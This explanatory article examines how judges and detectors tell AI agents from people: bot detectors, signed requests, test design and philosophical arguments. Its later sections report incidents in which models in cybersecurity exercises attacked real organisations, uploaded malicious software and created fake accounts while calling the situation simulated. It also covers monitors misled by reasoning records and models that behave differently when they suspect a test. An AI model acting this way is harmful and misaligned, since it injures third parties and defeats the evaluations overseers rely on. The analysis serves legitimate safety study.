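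Resemble AI gave even less detail about its testing when it released a behavioural detector on 29 October 2026. It said the detector had caught at least 98.8% of disguised agents, while six widely used tools had caught between 3.1% and 14.8%. According to Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, the company named the six tools but didn't publish the number of sessions, the agents it had tested or the rate at which its detector mistakes people for machines. Without that rate, a website owner can't tell how many customers the detector would turn away.

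### Agents that sign their requests

Agents can also declare their identities on the web, as in China's framework for agents. An ordinary declaration is a name in the request, which anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, adds a cryptographic signature. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs part of each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The check doesn't depend on how the visitor types or moves the mouse.

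A website can't rely on a name alone to identify an AI agent. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports, using data from the security company Cequence, that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent in one week of October 2026. The visits came from attackers testing stolen passwords on the sign-in page, and every attempt failed. If the real agent always signed its requests, the marketplace could have rejected the impostors for lacking a valid signature.

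But signing is voluntary. *FP-Agent* lists Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that don't sign, and agents that do can choose when, so an unsigned request may still come from an agent. A valid signature shows which operator's key signed the request, but not whether the user approved a particular purchase.

Pogorelec also describes the opposite case, in which a real agent presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser on a telephone company's website. It signed in, looked at bills and put devices in the basket. A browser update exposed the agent. The company's customers took about two weeks to install the new version, but about 98% of the agent's traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all the browsers together. This pattern was visible only across thousands of visits, so a judge who looked at one session would have missed it. The company let the traffic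 continue under monitoring because the visits appeared harmless.

That decision separates whether a visitor is a person from whether an agent is allowed, two questions that websites have usually treated as one. *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) argues that a planned protocol, PACT, will force websites to answer them separately. According to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026), Cloudflare is developing PACT with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, and the group plans to submit it for standardisation. It was not yet in operation at the end of July 2026.

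A website may not need to answer either question for many visits. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits Cequence examined in mid-October, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products. Cequence recommends saving extra checks for riskier steps, such as payments and changes to who controls an account.

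## How the design of the test changes the verdict

Some machines passed these tests and judges caught others almost every time, but the tests also differed widely.

| Case | Recording | Judge | People | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotPrize, 2012 | Live play in a shooting game | Other players | Players trying to win | Share of "human" verdicts | Two bots passed with 52%, while people averaged 40% |
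| Navigation Turing Test | Videos of a character walking | 60 Microsoft employees | Players who knew the map well | Forced choice | Fail: judges picked the person 77–84% of the time |
| SWE-Together's simulator | Whole coding sessions | Four annotators | Users of coding agents | Pass rate | 46%, reported as a pass |
| The same simulator, retested | Whole coding sessions | GPT-6 Luna | Users who had objected to something | Turing distance | Fail: 47.8 points out of 50 |
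| Turing-RL | Single chat replies | 360 recruited people | Users of chat assistants | Forced choice | Judges picked the simulator 57% of the time |
| TRACER | Whole customer chats | Annotators | Customers of a mobile app | Forced choice | Pass: annotators picked the customer 49.5% of the time |
| RecVerse | Shopping sessions | People | Shoppers at an online marketplace | Forced choice | Fail: judges picked the real session 74% of the time |
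| Phone gestures | Touch events | Rules and classifiers | Four groups, mainly young men | Detector accuracy | Fail: trained classifiers were 98–100% accurate on unmodified agents |
| Web browsing | Typing, scrolling and pointing | A classifier | 56 undergraduates | F1 | Fail: 0.9994 |

The table is not good evidence that simulated customers imitate people better than phone agents do, because the customers' judges read messages while the phone agents' judges measured the path of every swipe. The effect of a design choice is clearer when researchers test the same machine in two ways, as several did.

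### How much of the trace the judge sees

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared a desktop agent with sighted people and found that it used similar methods but very different clicks and keystrokes. A judge who read only a list of its methods, such as "added page numbers, saved the file", would have little evidence for telling it from a person, but a detector with the raw clicks and keystrokes would probably identify it immediately. The list may be enough for a designer who wants to know whether people will find a menu, but not for a website owner looking for automated visitors.

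The length of the excerpt being judged can even change which simulator does worst. When Kim and colleagues tested single replies, the goal-prompted simulator was much easier for their judge to spot than SWE-Together's, but over whole sessions SWE-Together's was slightly easier to spot. Its replies were hardly worse in long sessions. Their similarity to the real user's averaged 51.1 out of 100 in sessions with up to five user messages and 49.3 in those with nine or more. The judge probably spotted it by its passivity, which is mostly not visible in single replies.

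### Six tasks and 1,916 human judges

A much larger study from Gabriel Kreiman's group at Harvard Medical School compared human and machine judges. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. In the main tests, the judge saw one answer and decided whether it came from a person or a machine. The researchers call this a forced choice, but the judge had no second answer to compare it with.

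The table gives the average of the rates at which judges recognised human answers and machine answers. The classifiers were support vector machines, as was one of the phone detectors.

| Task | What the judge assessed | Human judges | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | A sentence describing a picture | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | One word prompted by another | 53% | Better than people |
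| Conversation | Up to 24 messages | 57% | 66%, from single sentences |
| Colour | The name of a picture's main colour | 58% | Worse than people |
| Objects | Three words for things in a picture | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | Where someone looked in a picture | 57% | 80% |

Only the eye-movement task tests behaviour. The researchers class the colour and object tasks as vision tasks, but the answers are words. In the eye-movement task, people looked freely at a picture or searched it for a particular object while a device tracked their gaze, and the AI models predicted where a person would look.

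A check on the judges makes the models' success at this task less impressive. When the researchers placed the same eye movements over different pictures, judges were right only 50% of the time, though they caught 82% of extreme fakes, such as a gaze that stayed on one random point. So they could recognise a broken recording but not eye movements unrelated to the picture. The classifier did far better using only the positions of the first ten fixations, the points where the eyes come to rest. Most people have little experience of judging either eye movements or keystroke timings, so fooling untrained judges is weak evidence in either case.

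### Skill and training

The classifiers' advantage came partly from practice. The caption classifier had thousands of labelled examples, whereas most human judges had no feedback at all. Zhang and colleagues retrained it on 40 examples, the same number people received in a version with feedback, and people then did better than the classifier. The classifiers kept their lead on word associations, objects and eye movements. People's accuracy on eye movements was 57.5% without feedback and 62% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

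The 33 AI experts among the judges recognised machine answers more often than the other judges did, but were no better at recognising human ones. Judges' gender and education made no significant difference.

Machine judges without special training had mixed results. ChatGPT beat people on all three vision tasks, by up to 8 percentage points on eye movements, but people beat it by nearly 10 points on captions. The classifiers also did worse on machines missing from their training data, and they fell slightly behind people on conversations.

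The choice of judge changed which chatbot seemed most human. BlenderBot, an older chatbot from Meta, was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the conversation classifier. Many of the other models in the study are also old, but GPT-4o was later tested on all six tasks, and people's accuracy in detecting it ranged from 44% to 56%.

Reading more of a recorded conversation helped people only slightly, even when it ran to 48 messages. In a separate live test, judges who questioned a person and GPT-3.5 correctly identified which was which every time. With a version of Llama 3 whose safeguards the researchers had disabled, judges made mistakes, but fewer as they asked more questions.

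The live test changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the questions themselves helped the judges. Judges compared two partners, and GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to answer because it was an AI. Its response times also differed from people's, so judges could use timing as well as words.

### One trace or two

Judges may identify speakers more accurately when they can compare a person with a machine. In recorded conversations between the two, they identified the people 68% of the time and the machines 56% of the time, an average of 62%. When both speakers were human or both were machines, the average was about 54%. Another possible explanation is that the machines wrote differently when talking to people. At one point the paper says that judges spotted machines more often when two machines were talking, but its figures show the opposite.

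The test format alone can decide whether a machine passes. On the colour task, judges called 55% of human answers and 39% of machine answers human, which is 58% accuracy on single answers. The bell-curve formulas given earlier predict about 61% accuracy when judges must pick the human answer from a human-machine pair. If machines pass when accuracy is within ten points of chance (50%), these machines would pass in the first format and fail in the second, ignoring sampling error.

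Single verdicts also need a human score for comparison, as the BotPrize showed.

### Who counts as human

Many computer users behave differently from the students, Microsoft employees and young men who are easy to recruit. For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks on a Windows computer. MAP later analysed these recordings.

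The blind and low-vision participants used no mouse actions and pressed about 179 keys per task, 72% of them arrow keys or Tab. Sighted participants averaged 52 mouse actions and 21 key presses, and finished in 92 seconds, compared with 211 for the blind and low-vision participants. The screen-reader users often paused to let the speech finish, and repeated an action to check that it had worked. A judge used to sighted people could see those pauses and repetitions as mechanical, just like the long runs of Tab presses.

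The classifier in *FP-Agent* could make a similar mistake. The researchers entered −1 for any feature that a session had no data for. The agents' pointers jumped straight to their targets, so they left no path whose curve could be measured. A person who used only the keyboard would also leave no path. That person's typing might still distinguish them from an agent, but the paper reports no separate test on such visitors.

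A low average rate of false alarms can hide this problem. If group g makes up a share w of the human visitors and the detector wrongly flags a fraction f of that group, then

overall false-alarm rate = sum of w × f over all groups.

Suppose 2% of human visitors use only a keyboard, and a detector wrongly flags 80% of them but just 1% of everyone else. It would wrongly flag only 2.6% of human visitors overall, but about 62% of those flagged would be keyboard-only users. A random sample of 56 human visitors would have a 32% chance of including no keyboard-only users.

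Older people may face the same risk on phones. Zhu and colleagues found that one agent, UI-TARS, typically left 5 to 10 seconds between actions, while most people's pauses were much shorter. Someone who reads slowly or listens to a screen reader could easily wait that long. Experts can look suspicious for the opposite reason. A BotPrize judge doubted that one player was human because the player was so skilled.

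Even a person's choice of software can get them mistaken for a bot. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) describes a detector that looks for contradictions in browser fingerprints. It wrongly flagged a small share of real users, and privacy tools could cause such errors. The researchers suggest showing flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, but a picture puzzle could still keep a blind visitor out.

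Including more kinds of people doesn't help if researchers then average them together. An agent that used a mouse for half its tasks and pressed Tab repeatedly for the rest might match the average of the sighted and blind participants without resembling either group. Even in a study designed to include blind people, the oldest blind participant was 44 and the group had used screen readers for an average of 14 years, so the study provides little evidence about older blind people or beginners.

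The right comparison group depends on what the test is for. In the accessibility study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78% of tasks under normal conditions, close to the 85% for blind and low-vision participants, but only 42% when it could use only the keyboard. A designer who used it to test keyboard access would see many failures that real screen-reader users would avoid.

### What a report of a test should state

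Readers could spot most of the faults in these cases if researchers always stated:

- The agent's version, control software and instructions, and the date of the test. Skyvern's typing speed came from a setting in its code, and ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during the study.
- The layers of the trace that the judge saw and the length of each trace, preferably with scores for several lengths.
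- Any difference in how they recorded people and agents. The students in *FP-Agent* used their own computers and a separate version of the website, which disabled some scripts to protect their privacy. Differences between groups of people matter too. All the blind and low-vision participants in the accessibility study worked through a remote connection, while five of the eight sighted ones used the laptop in person.
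- The number of people, how they were recruited, and their ages, experience and assistive technology, with false-alarm rates for each group.
- The judges' experience, instructions and practice, and whether they could catch obvious fakes. For a detector, readers also need to know whether the same people or agents appeared in both the training and the test data.
- Whether judges saw one trace or two. For single traces, the report should give separate rates for people and machines, because a judge who calls everyone human also scores 50%.
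- The number of judges, sessions and judgements, a confidence interval that allows for repeated judgements, and any equivalence margin fixed in advance.

Wu and colleagues call simulated and real users indistinguishable. They could instead have reported that four annotators, judging whole coding sessions from 52 tasks, picked the real user in 54% of 312 forced choices, and that no equivalence margin was fixed in advance. It would also help to know whether the annotators were programmers, which the protocol description omits.

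## What a result shows about ability and intentions

A judge may be unable to tell an agent's session from a person's even if the agent is less capable, or may spot the agent at once even if it is just as capable. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about whether passing for a person shows equal ability, but nearly always with a live conversation in mind. Most behavioural tests use recordings, which weakens some of the philosophers' arguments and strengthens others.

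### Behaviour as evidence of a mind

Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so we assume that other people think because of what they say and do. Turing saw no reason to demand more of a machine. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defends this view, and argues that the supposedly better tests critics propose are either arbitrary or already part of a broad enough test of behaviour. For example, if a critic insists that a thinking thing must recognise a cup when it sees one, the test can include that task.

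The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* discusses Harnad's Total Turing Test among the harder alternatives to Turing's version. The machine has to cope with objects and people in the world as well as typed questions. Harnad claims that we have no better evidence that other people think, but he doesn't claim that passing would prove that a machine does.

A test with a mouse and a screen is a small step towards Harnad's version of the Turing test, because the agent has to perceive and act. But Harnad's argument depends on the range of behaviour. We have seen our neighbours deal with many unplanned situations, whereas a recording of someone ordering a phone charger shows only one situation. If we assume that the shopper in the recording has a mind, it's mostly because we already know that shoppers are people.

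The philosopher James Moor made a more modest case in 1976, treating a pass as evidence of intelligence, which later findings could overturn. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, describes this as reasoning to the best explanation. A critic replied that "it is following a certain program" explained a pass better than "it is intelligent". With recorded behaviour, there are even simpler explanations to rule out.

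### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in any typed conversation of up to an hour. Its makers based the replies on what one person, Aunt Bertha, would have said. The machine looks up the conversation so far and sends the stored reply. It would pass any one-hour test, but all the intelligence in its answers would be Aunt Bertha's. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its behaviour.

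Shieber, a computer scientist, accepts that such a machine is logically possible but argues that a live test can rule it out in practice. He borrows from interactive proofs, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering challenges that the second party picks at random and does not reveal in advance.

Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations. If an interrogator picks k conversations at random, the chance that the machine responds sensibly in more than three-quarters of them is less than

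e^(−k/16).

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The interrogator thus learns something about conversations that never happened, because the machine couldn't know which ones would take place.

A lookup table covering every possible conversation grows exponentially with the length of the conversations. Shieber generously estimates that the universe can hold 10²⁰⁰ bits of information. English carries about one bit per character, so a complete table would exceed that capacity after about 670 characters, since 2⁶⁷⁰ is roughly 10²⁰⁰. That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Anything that keeps passing longer live tests must therefore produce its replies without looking them all up.

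Shieber offers this as an analogy rather than a formal proof. Real interrogators don't choose at random from all possible conversations, but they can follow up a suspicious answer, which may make them harder to fool. Shieber answers only Block's objection and leaves open whether another might succeed.

### Replaying a recording

An interactive proof convinces only the person who picks the challenges. Someone who later reads the transcript, as the judge in a displaced test does, doesn't know whether the challenges were random and secret. The interrogator might have agreed the questions with the machine's makers, or kept to a subject that the machine handles well. Shieber compares this to a "cooked demo", which impresses the audience but not the people who prepared it.

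A company could record 200 people ordering a charger from a test shop, then build an "agent" that picks one of the recordings and repeats the same inputs at the same times. If the shop hasn't changed, the order goes through. Because the inputs came from people, even the best possible judge of single sessions would be right only half the time, and the program would have a pass rate of 50%. But the program can't shop, because it would click on an empty part of the page if the "buy" button moved, and it would order a charger if someone asked for a kettle.

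Block's machine needs an impossibly large table because the interrogator keeps making choices. With b possible choices at each of n steps, the table has to cover bⁿ different sequences. Ten choices at each of 20 steps would make 10²⁰ sequences. When the task is fixed and nothing unexpected happens, b is 1, and the table needs to contain only a single recording.

A replayed recording can sometimes pass even when it doesn't fit its surroundings. In the eye-movement tests at Harvard, human judges did no better than guessing when researchers placed recorded eye movements over the wrong picture. A judge who saw many sessions might still notice that some were identical.

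Copying can work in live tests too. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. He seems to play brilliantly but doesn't need to know anything about chess. The game character MirrorBot did something similar by recording its opponents' movements and playing them back. A live judge can expose such copying by doing something that calls for a different response, but only if the judge thinks to do so.

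The researchers who run a displaced test are better placed than its judge to assess the agent's ability, because they can choose tasks that its developers haven't seen, move the buttons between runs and check whether the right product arrived. If the agent still succeeds, that is good evidence of ability, whatever the judge thinks of the recording. Readers have to trust that the researchers did this, but, as Shieber acknowledges, they have to trust published experiments in general.

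### Human experience and intelligence

Robert French objected in 1990 that Turing's test is too hard. He imagined islanders who have seen no flying animals except seagulls. They devise a test of flight that only something indistinguishable from a seagull can pass, so aeroplanes and bats fail. French argued that Turing's test similarly detects whether something has lived as a human, which isn't the same as being intelligent.

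In one of French's examples, people can readily say whether the invented word "Flugly" would suit a teddy bear better than a glamorous film star, though no dictionary defines it. In another, people recognise the word "butter" faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator who had measured such effects in people beforehand could use them to unmask a machine that was otherwise perfectly intelligent.

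Recordings of raw input strengthen French's objection. French needed carefully chosen questions to reveal these effects, but a log of keystrokes or swipes is full of details that depend on having fingers. However intelligent it is, a machine without hands has no reason to space its keystrokes as the students at Davis did.

The objection is weaker when the judge sees only methods or goals. Reading the reviews before buying an unfamiliar charger is sensible for both a person and a machine, so an agent that skips them might lack ability as well as human experience.

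### Caught after completing the task

Shieber considers it uncontroversial that something intelligent could fail the test. This happens often in behavioural tests, because a judge can identify an agent by its being faster, slower or more direct than a person. The office agents were much quicker than professionals on tasks where both succeeded, one phone agent paused longer than most people, and the web agents' pointers jumped straight to their targets.

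None of this shows that the agents were bad at their tasks. If Skyvern's developers changed the typing speed set in its code, the agent would be harder to recognise but no better at booking flights.

An agent may have to hide its abilities to pass. Turing expected interrogators to use arithmetic problems to expose the machine, and suggested that it could make deliberate mistakes so that its accuracy wouldn't give it away. Walsh complains that the game inherently rewards deception. Programs in the Loebner Prize, a long-running chatbot contest, changed the subject when a question was hard, posed as non-native speakers or behaved whimsically so that their lapses would seem in character. Their success showed their programmers' skill at misleading judges more than it showed the programs' intelligence.

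Walsh contrasts this with questions that have a right answer, where being charming or evasive doesn't help a program. For example, if a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because "it's too big", which of the two is too big? Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

Sometimes the clue that gives an agent away does reveal a lack of ability. An agent that invents the figures on a scanned bill has failed at the task, and a judge may identify it for that reason. But the invented figures are evidence of the failure whether or not the judge notices them.

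### Four claims to keep apart

Reports of these tests often switch between four claims about an agent, each of which needs different evidence. For each claim, the table gives an example of how it can be true or false independently of the others.

| Claim | How to test it | Example from the earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| It completes the task | Check the order, booking or file | Six web agents completed their tasks on a site protected by Cloudflare, but a classifier recognised them |
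| It looks human | Ask a judge | Judges picked the real customer over a partly trained simulator only 61.8% of the time, but 12% of its customers left contact details, against 51% of real ones |
| It predicts people | Compare its choices or results with those of people it hasn't seen | A judge easily spotted Osim-8B, but it forecast an agent's success with real users better than Claude Opus 5 did |
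| It works as people do | Change the situation and see whether both respond alike | People and agents avoided about two-thirds of manipulative designs, but apparently for different reasons |

The strongest of the four claims is that an agent works as people do. If this were true in every respect, the agent would also look human, predict what people do, and complete tasks about as often as they do, but none of those three things implies that it works as people do.

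Suppose an agent and a group of shoppers both choose the cheapest charger 60% of the time. The shop then hides its delivery fees until the last page. If most people go back and compare totals while the agent buys anyway, the earlier agreement was partly a coincidence, and a hundred more recordings made before the change might not have revealed the difference.

Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A customer who has an agent order a charger wants the charger to arrive, a games studio wants its characters to look human, and a shop planning to change its prices wants to know what buyers will do. A psychologist who uses an agent to study human decisions needs it to make decisions the way people do, and gains the least from a high pass rate.

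### One trace, several goals

Intentions are even harder to infer from a recording, because visitors with different aims could make exactly the same clicks at the same speed. For example, a visitor might sign in to a telephone company's website, download the last three bills and change the postal address. This could be an AI assistant acting for a customer who is moving house, a fraudster using a stolen password to collect documents in the victim's name, or a security researcher using a test account, with the company's permission, to see whether the site asks for confirmation.

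Probability theory shows what the clicks can add. For any two explanations of a session,

odds after seeing the clicks = odds before × (chance of these clicks under one explanation ÷ chance under the other).

If all three kinds of visitor would produce these clicks equally often, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. For example, if 970 of 1,000 such sessions are by assistants, 20 by researchers and 10 by fraudsters, the chance of fraud is 1% both before and after anyone looks at the clicks.

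Further actions can raise the chance of fraud. Suppose half of the fraudsters go on to order three phones to the new address, compared with 1% of the assistants and none of the researchers. That leaves about 5 fraudsters and 10 assistants, so the chance of fraud rises to about 34%. Even then, whether the order is honest or a theft depends on whether the customer asked for the phones, which the company can find out only by looking beyond the session.

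### Human-like by training or by intent

Human-like behaviour doesn't by itself show that an agent aims to deceive. A simulated customer may write "ok thx" only because it learned from real customers who wrote that way.

Intent to deceive is harder to rule out when training rewards a simulator for being judged human, since replies that fool the judge become more common. But such training can produce these replies in a system that does not represent what a judge might think, just as a moth can match the bark of a tree without planning to mislead birds. The aim of passing as human belongs to the designers, or to an owner who tells the agent to pose as a person.

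A deceiver in the ordinary sense acts as it does because it expects to give someone a false belief. It would act differently if it expected to mislead nobody or had nothing to gain. Researchers can look for that difference in several ways.

One way to test whether a behaviour is intentional is to change the incentives. If an agent pauses before each click, researchers could run it on three copies of a website, one that allows automated visitors, one that bans them and one with no stated policy. If the pauses are the same on all three, they are probably a habit or a setting. If they appear only where the site bans agents, they depend on the risk of detection. Even that isn't conclusive evidence of intent, because training might have rewarded slower clicks on such pages without giving the agent any aim of its own.

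The agent's reasoning record, the text that a language model writes for itself between actions, could help to show whether the agent intended to avoid detection. A note such as "slow down so the site doesn't notice" would be strong evidence that it did. The absence of such a note would be weaker evidence that it didn't, since models don't write down everything that affects their actions. Researchers can also measure activity inside the model and look for signs of an intention it hasn't written down, but these measurements are hard to interpret.

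### How Anthropic judged its models' intentions

A detailed attempt to combine such evidence followed a series of accidents in cybersecurity tests. The models had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they attacked real organisations.

In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported three incidents and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that interpretation, disclosed a fourth incident and published a much longer assessment. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they wrote.

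In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public collection of Python programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as simulated.

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. They showed fresh copies of the model each response it had received from outside systems, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. In the original session, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the system was real.

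The researchers also stopped the record at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real people. It admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question came as a note that the operators would not see. When the model conceded some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. Some of its answers contradicted each other, so they can't all have been honest reports of one belief.

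### Changing the evidence in front of the model

Questioning a model still relies on what it says about itself, so the researchers edited the records of three incidents and let the models continue from that point to see which changes affected their actions.

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs of the real internet | Wrote that the target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way |
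| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0% |
| Unreleased research model | A fictitious name in place of a real company's | Broke off the attack 0% of the time instead of 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing an established business | Engaged with the company's system 67% of the time instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading data |
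| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The results show differences between models whose actions looked much the same. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and its behaviour depended on whether it had permission. Mythos 5 kept going when it had good reason to doubt its story that it was in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence against that story was conclusive. Even then, in 22% of the continuations, it looked for a simulated place to upload the software.

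A single recording can mislead. In the original session, the research model recognised a real company's name and broke off the attack, which looks like good judgement. But when the researchers restarted it from that moment for up to ten more actions, it broke off only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of breaking off in each further stretch of ten actions, about half of such sessions would end within 120 actions. If the outcomes of successive stretches were closely linked, many sessions might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is nearer the truth.

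Measurements inside the models added little. One tool translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output included a sign that they were real. This might mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but the tool's output can also be made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

The company concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or had tried to hide what they did. The experiments support the first conclusion well. The second is less certain because the investigation could have missed such signs, and the company was investigating its own products. Language models also classified most of the answers. METR, an independent research organisation, has agreed to investigate the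 same incidents.

The investigation also shows that reasoning records can mislead a judge. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 session to an automated monitor that looks for sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when the model's reasoning was left out, but only about 1% when it was included, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat the actions as acceptable.

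### When an agent poses as people

In a separate incident, Mythos 5 did pose as people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the model in July 2026, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

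The fake accounts are much better evidence of deception than a human-looking swipe or a spelling mistake, because nobody had asked for them and they made sense only if someone believed they were real. But the model often wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the test. If it believed that, it was trying to fool a character in an exercise, as a player might in a game.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this excuse in simulated versions of the incident. The model gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. A sincere belief that nobody could get hurt therefore can't explain all of the behaviour. This doesn't show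 that the model wanted to harm anyone, since attacking was also a way to finish its task.

### Models that suspect a test

If an agent acts differently when it suspects a test, the recording may not reliably show how it acts in real use. The incidents raise this problem for every test judged on recorded behaviour, including those unrelated to security.

Such suspicion is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under test in 96% of cases. The tests were meant to reveal misbehaviour, and an ordinary shopping task might arouse less suspicion.

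A model can consider that something might be a test without acting differently because of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) makes this distinction and complains that the company measures awareness much better than its effect on behaviour. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, it used internal measurements to look for cases where awareness of a test seemed to affect a specific choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema points out, that figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

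A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let a be the rate of some bad behaviour when the model suspects a test, and b the rate when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test sessions, then

rate in the test = 0.96a + 0.04b.

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious and misbehaves half the time when it isn't. If 96% of test sessions aroused suspicion, the test would show a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If only 10% of sessions in real use aroused suspicion, the rate there would be 45%.

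Running more sessions of the same kind would help only slowly. In 100 test sessions, there would be about four in which the model did not suspect a test. If it behaved well in all four, its true rate of misbehaviour in such sessions could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Those four sessions might also be unusual in other ways, such as having a task too simple to look like a trap.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated something about the situation as fake. A model that behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real might look more dangerous in a test than it would be in use. Researchers therefore can't correct for suspicion by always assuming that real behaviour is worse than test behaviour.

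Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. The PyPI incident supports this, since a model that excuses its actions this way may be wrong about being in a simulation. But some actions are harmless in a mock-up. For example, a person testing a dummy shop might enter a made-up card number without being dishonest.

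Computer-use agents do something similar. Anthropic found that during training on mock websites and applications, Mythos 5 sometimes guessed passwords, invented personal details or used a colleague's payment card, and justified it by saying the environment wasn't real. This happened in about 0.025% of training episodes, mostly on tasks where a fault had made the intended solution impossible. The company suspects practising in so many simulations has made its models too ready to assume they are in one.

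An agent on a test website may have similar clues, such as the random addresses in the Davis study, which no real airline or shop would use. An agent that noticed them might fill in the form less carefully than it would if it were spending its owner's money. The students also knew they were in a study, and they had nothing at stake when they booked the flight.

Researchers could measure the effect by randomly assigning agents to a site with an ordinary address or one that looks like a test, while keeping the task the same. If the typing, choices and corrections match, the recorded behaviour is more likely to carry over to real use. Recordings of real customers' agents would be more direct evidence, but researchers would need the customers' consent and would have much less control over the tasks.
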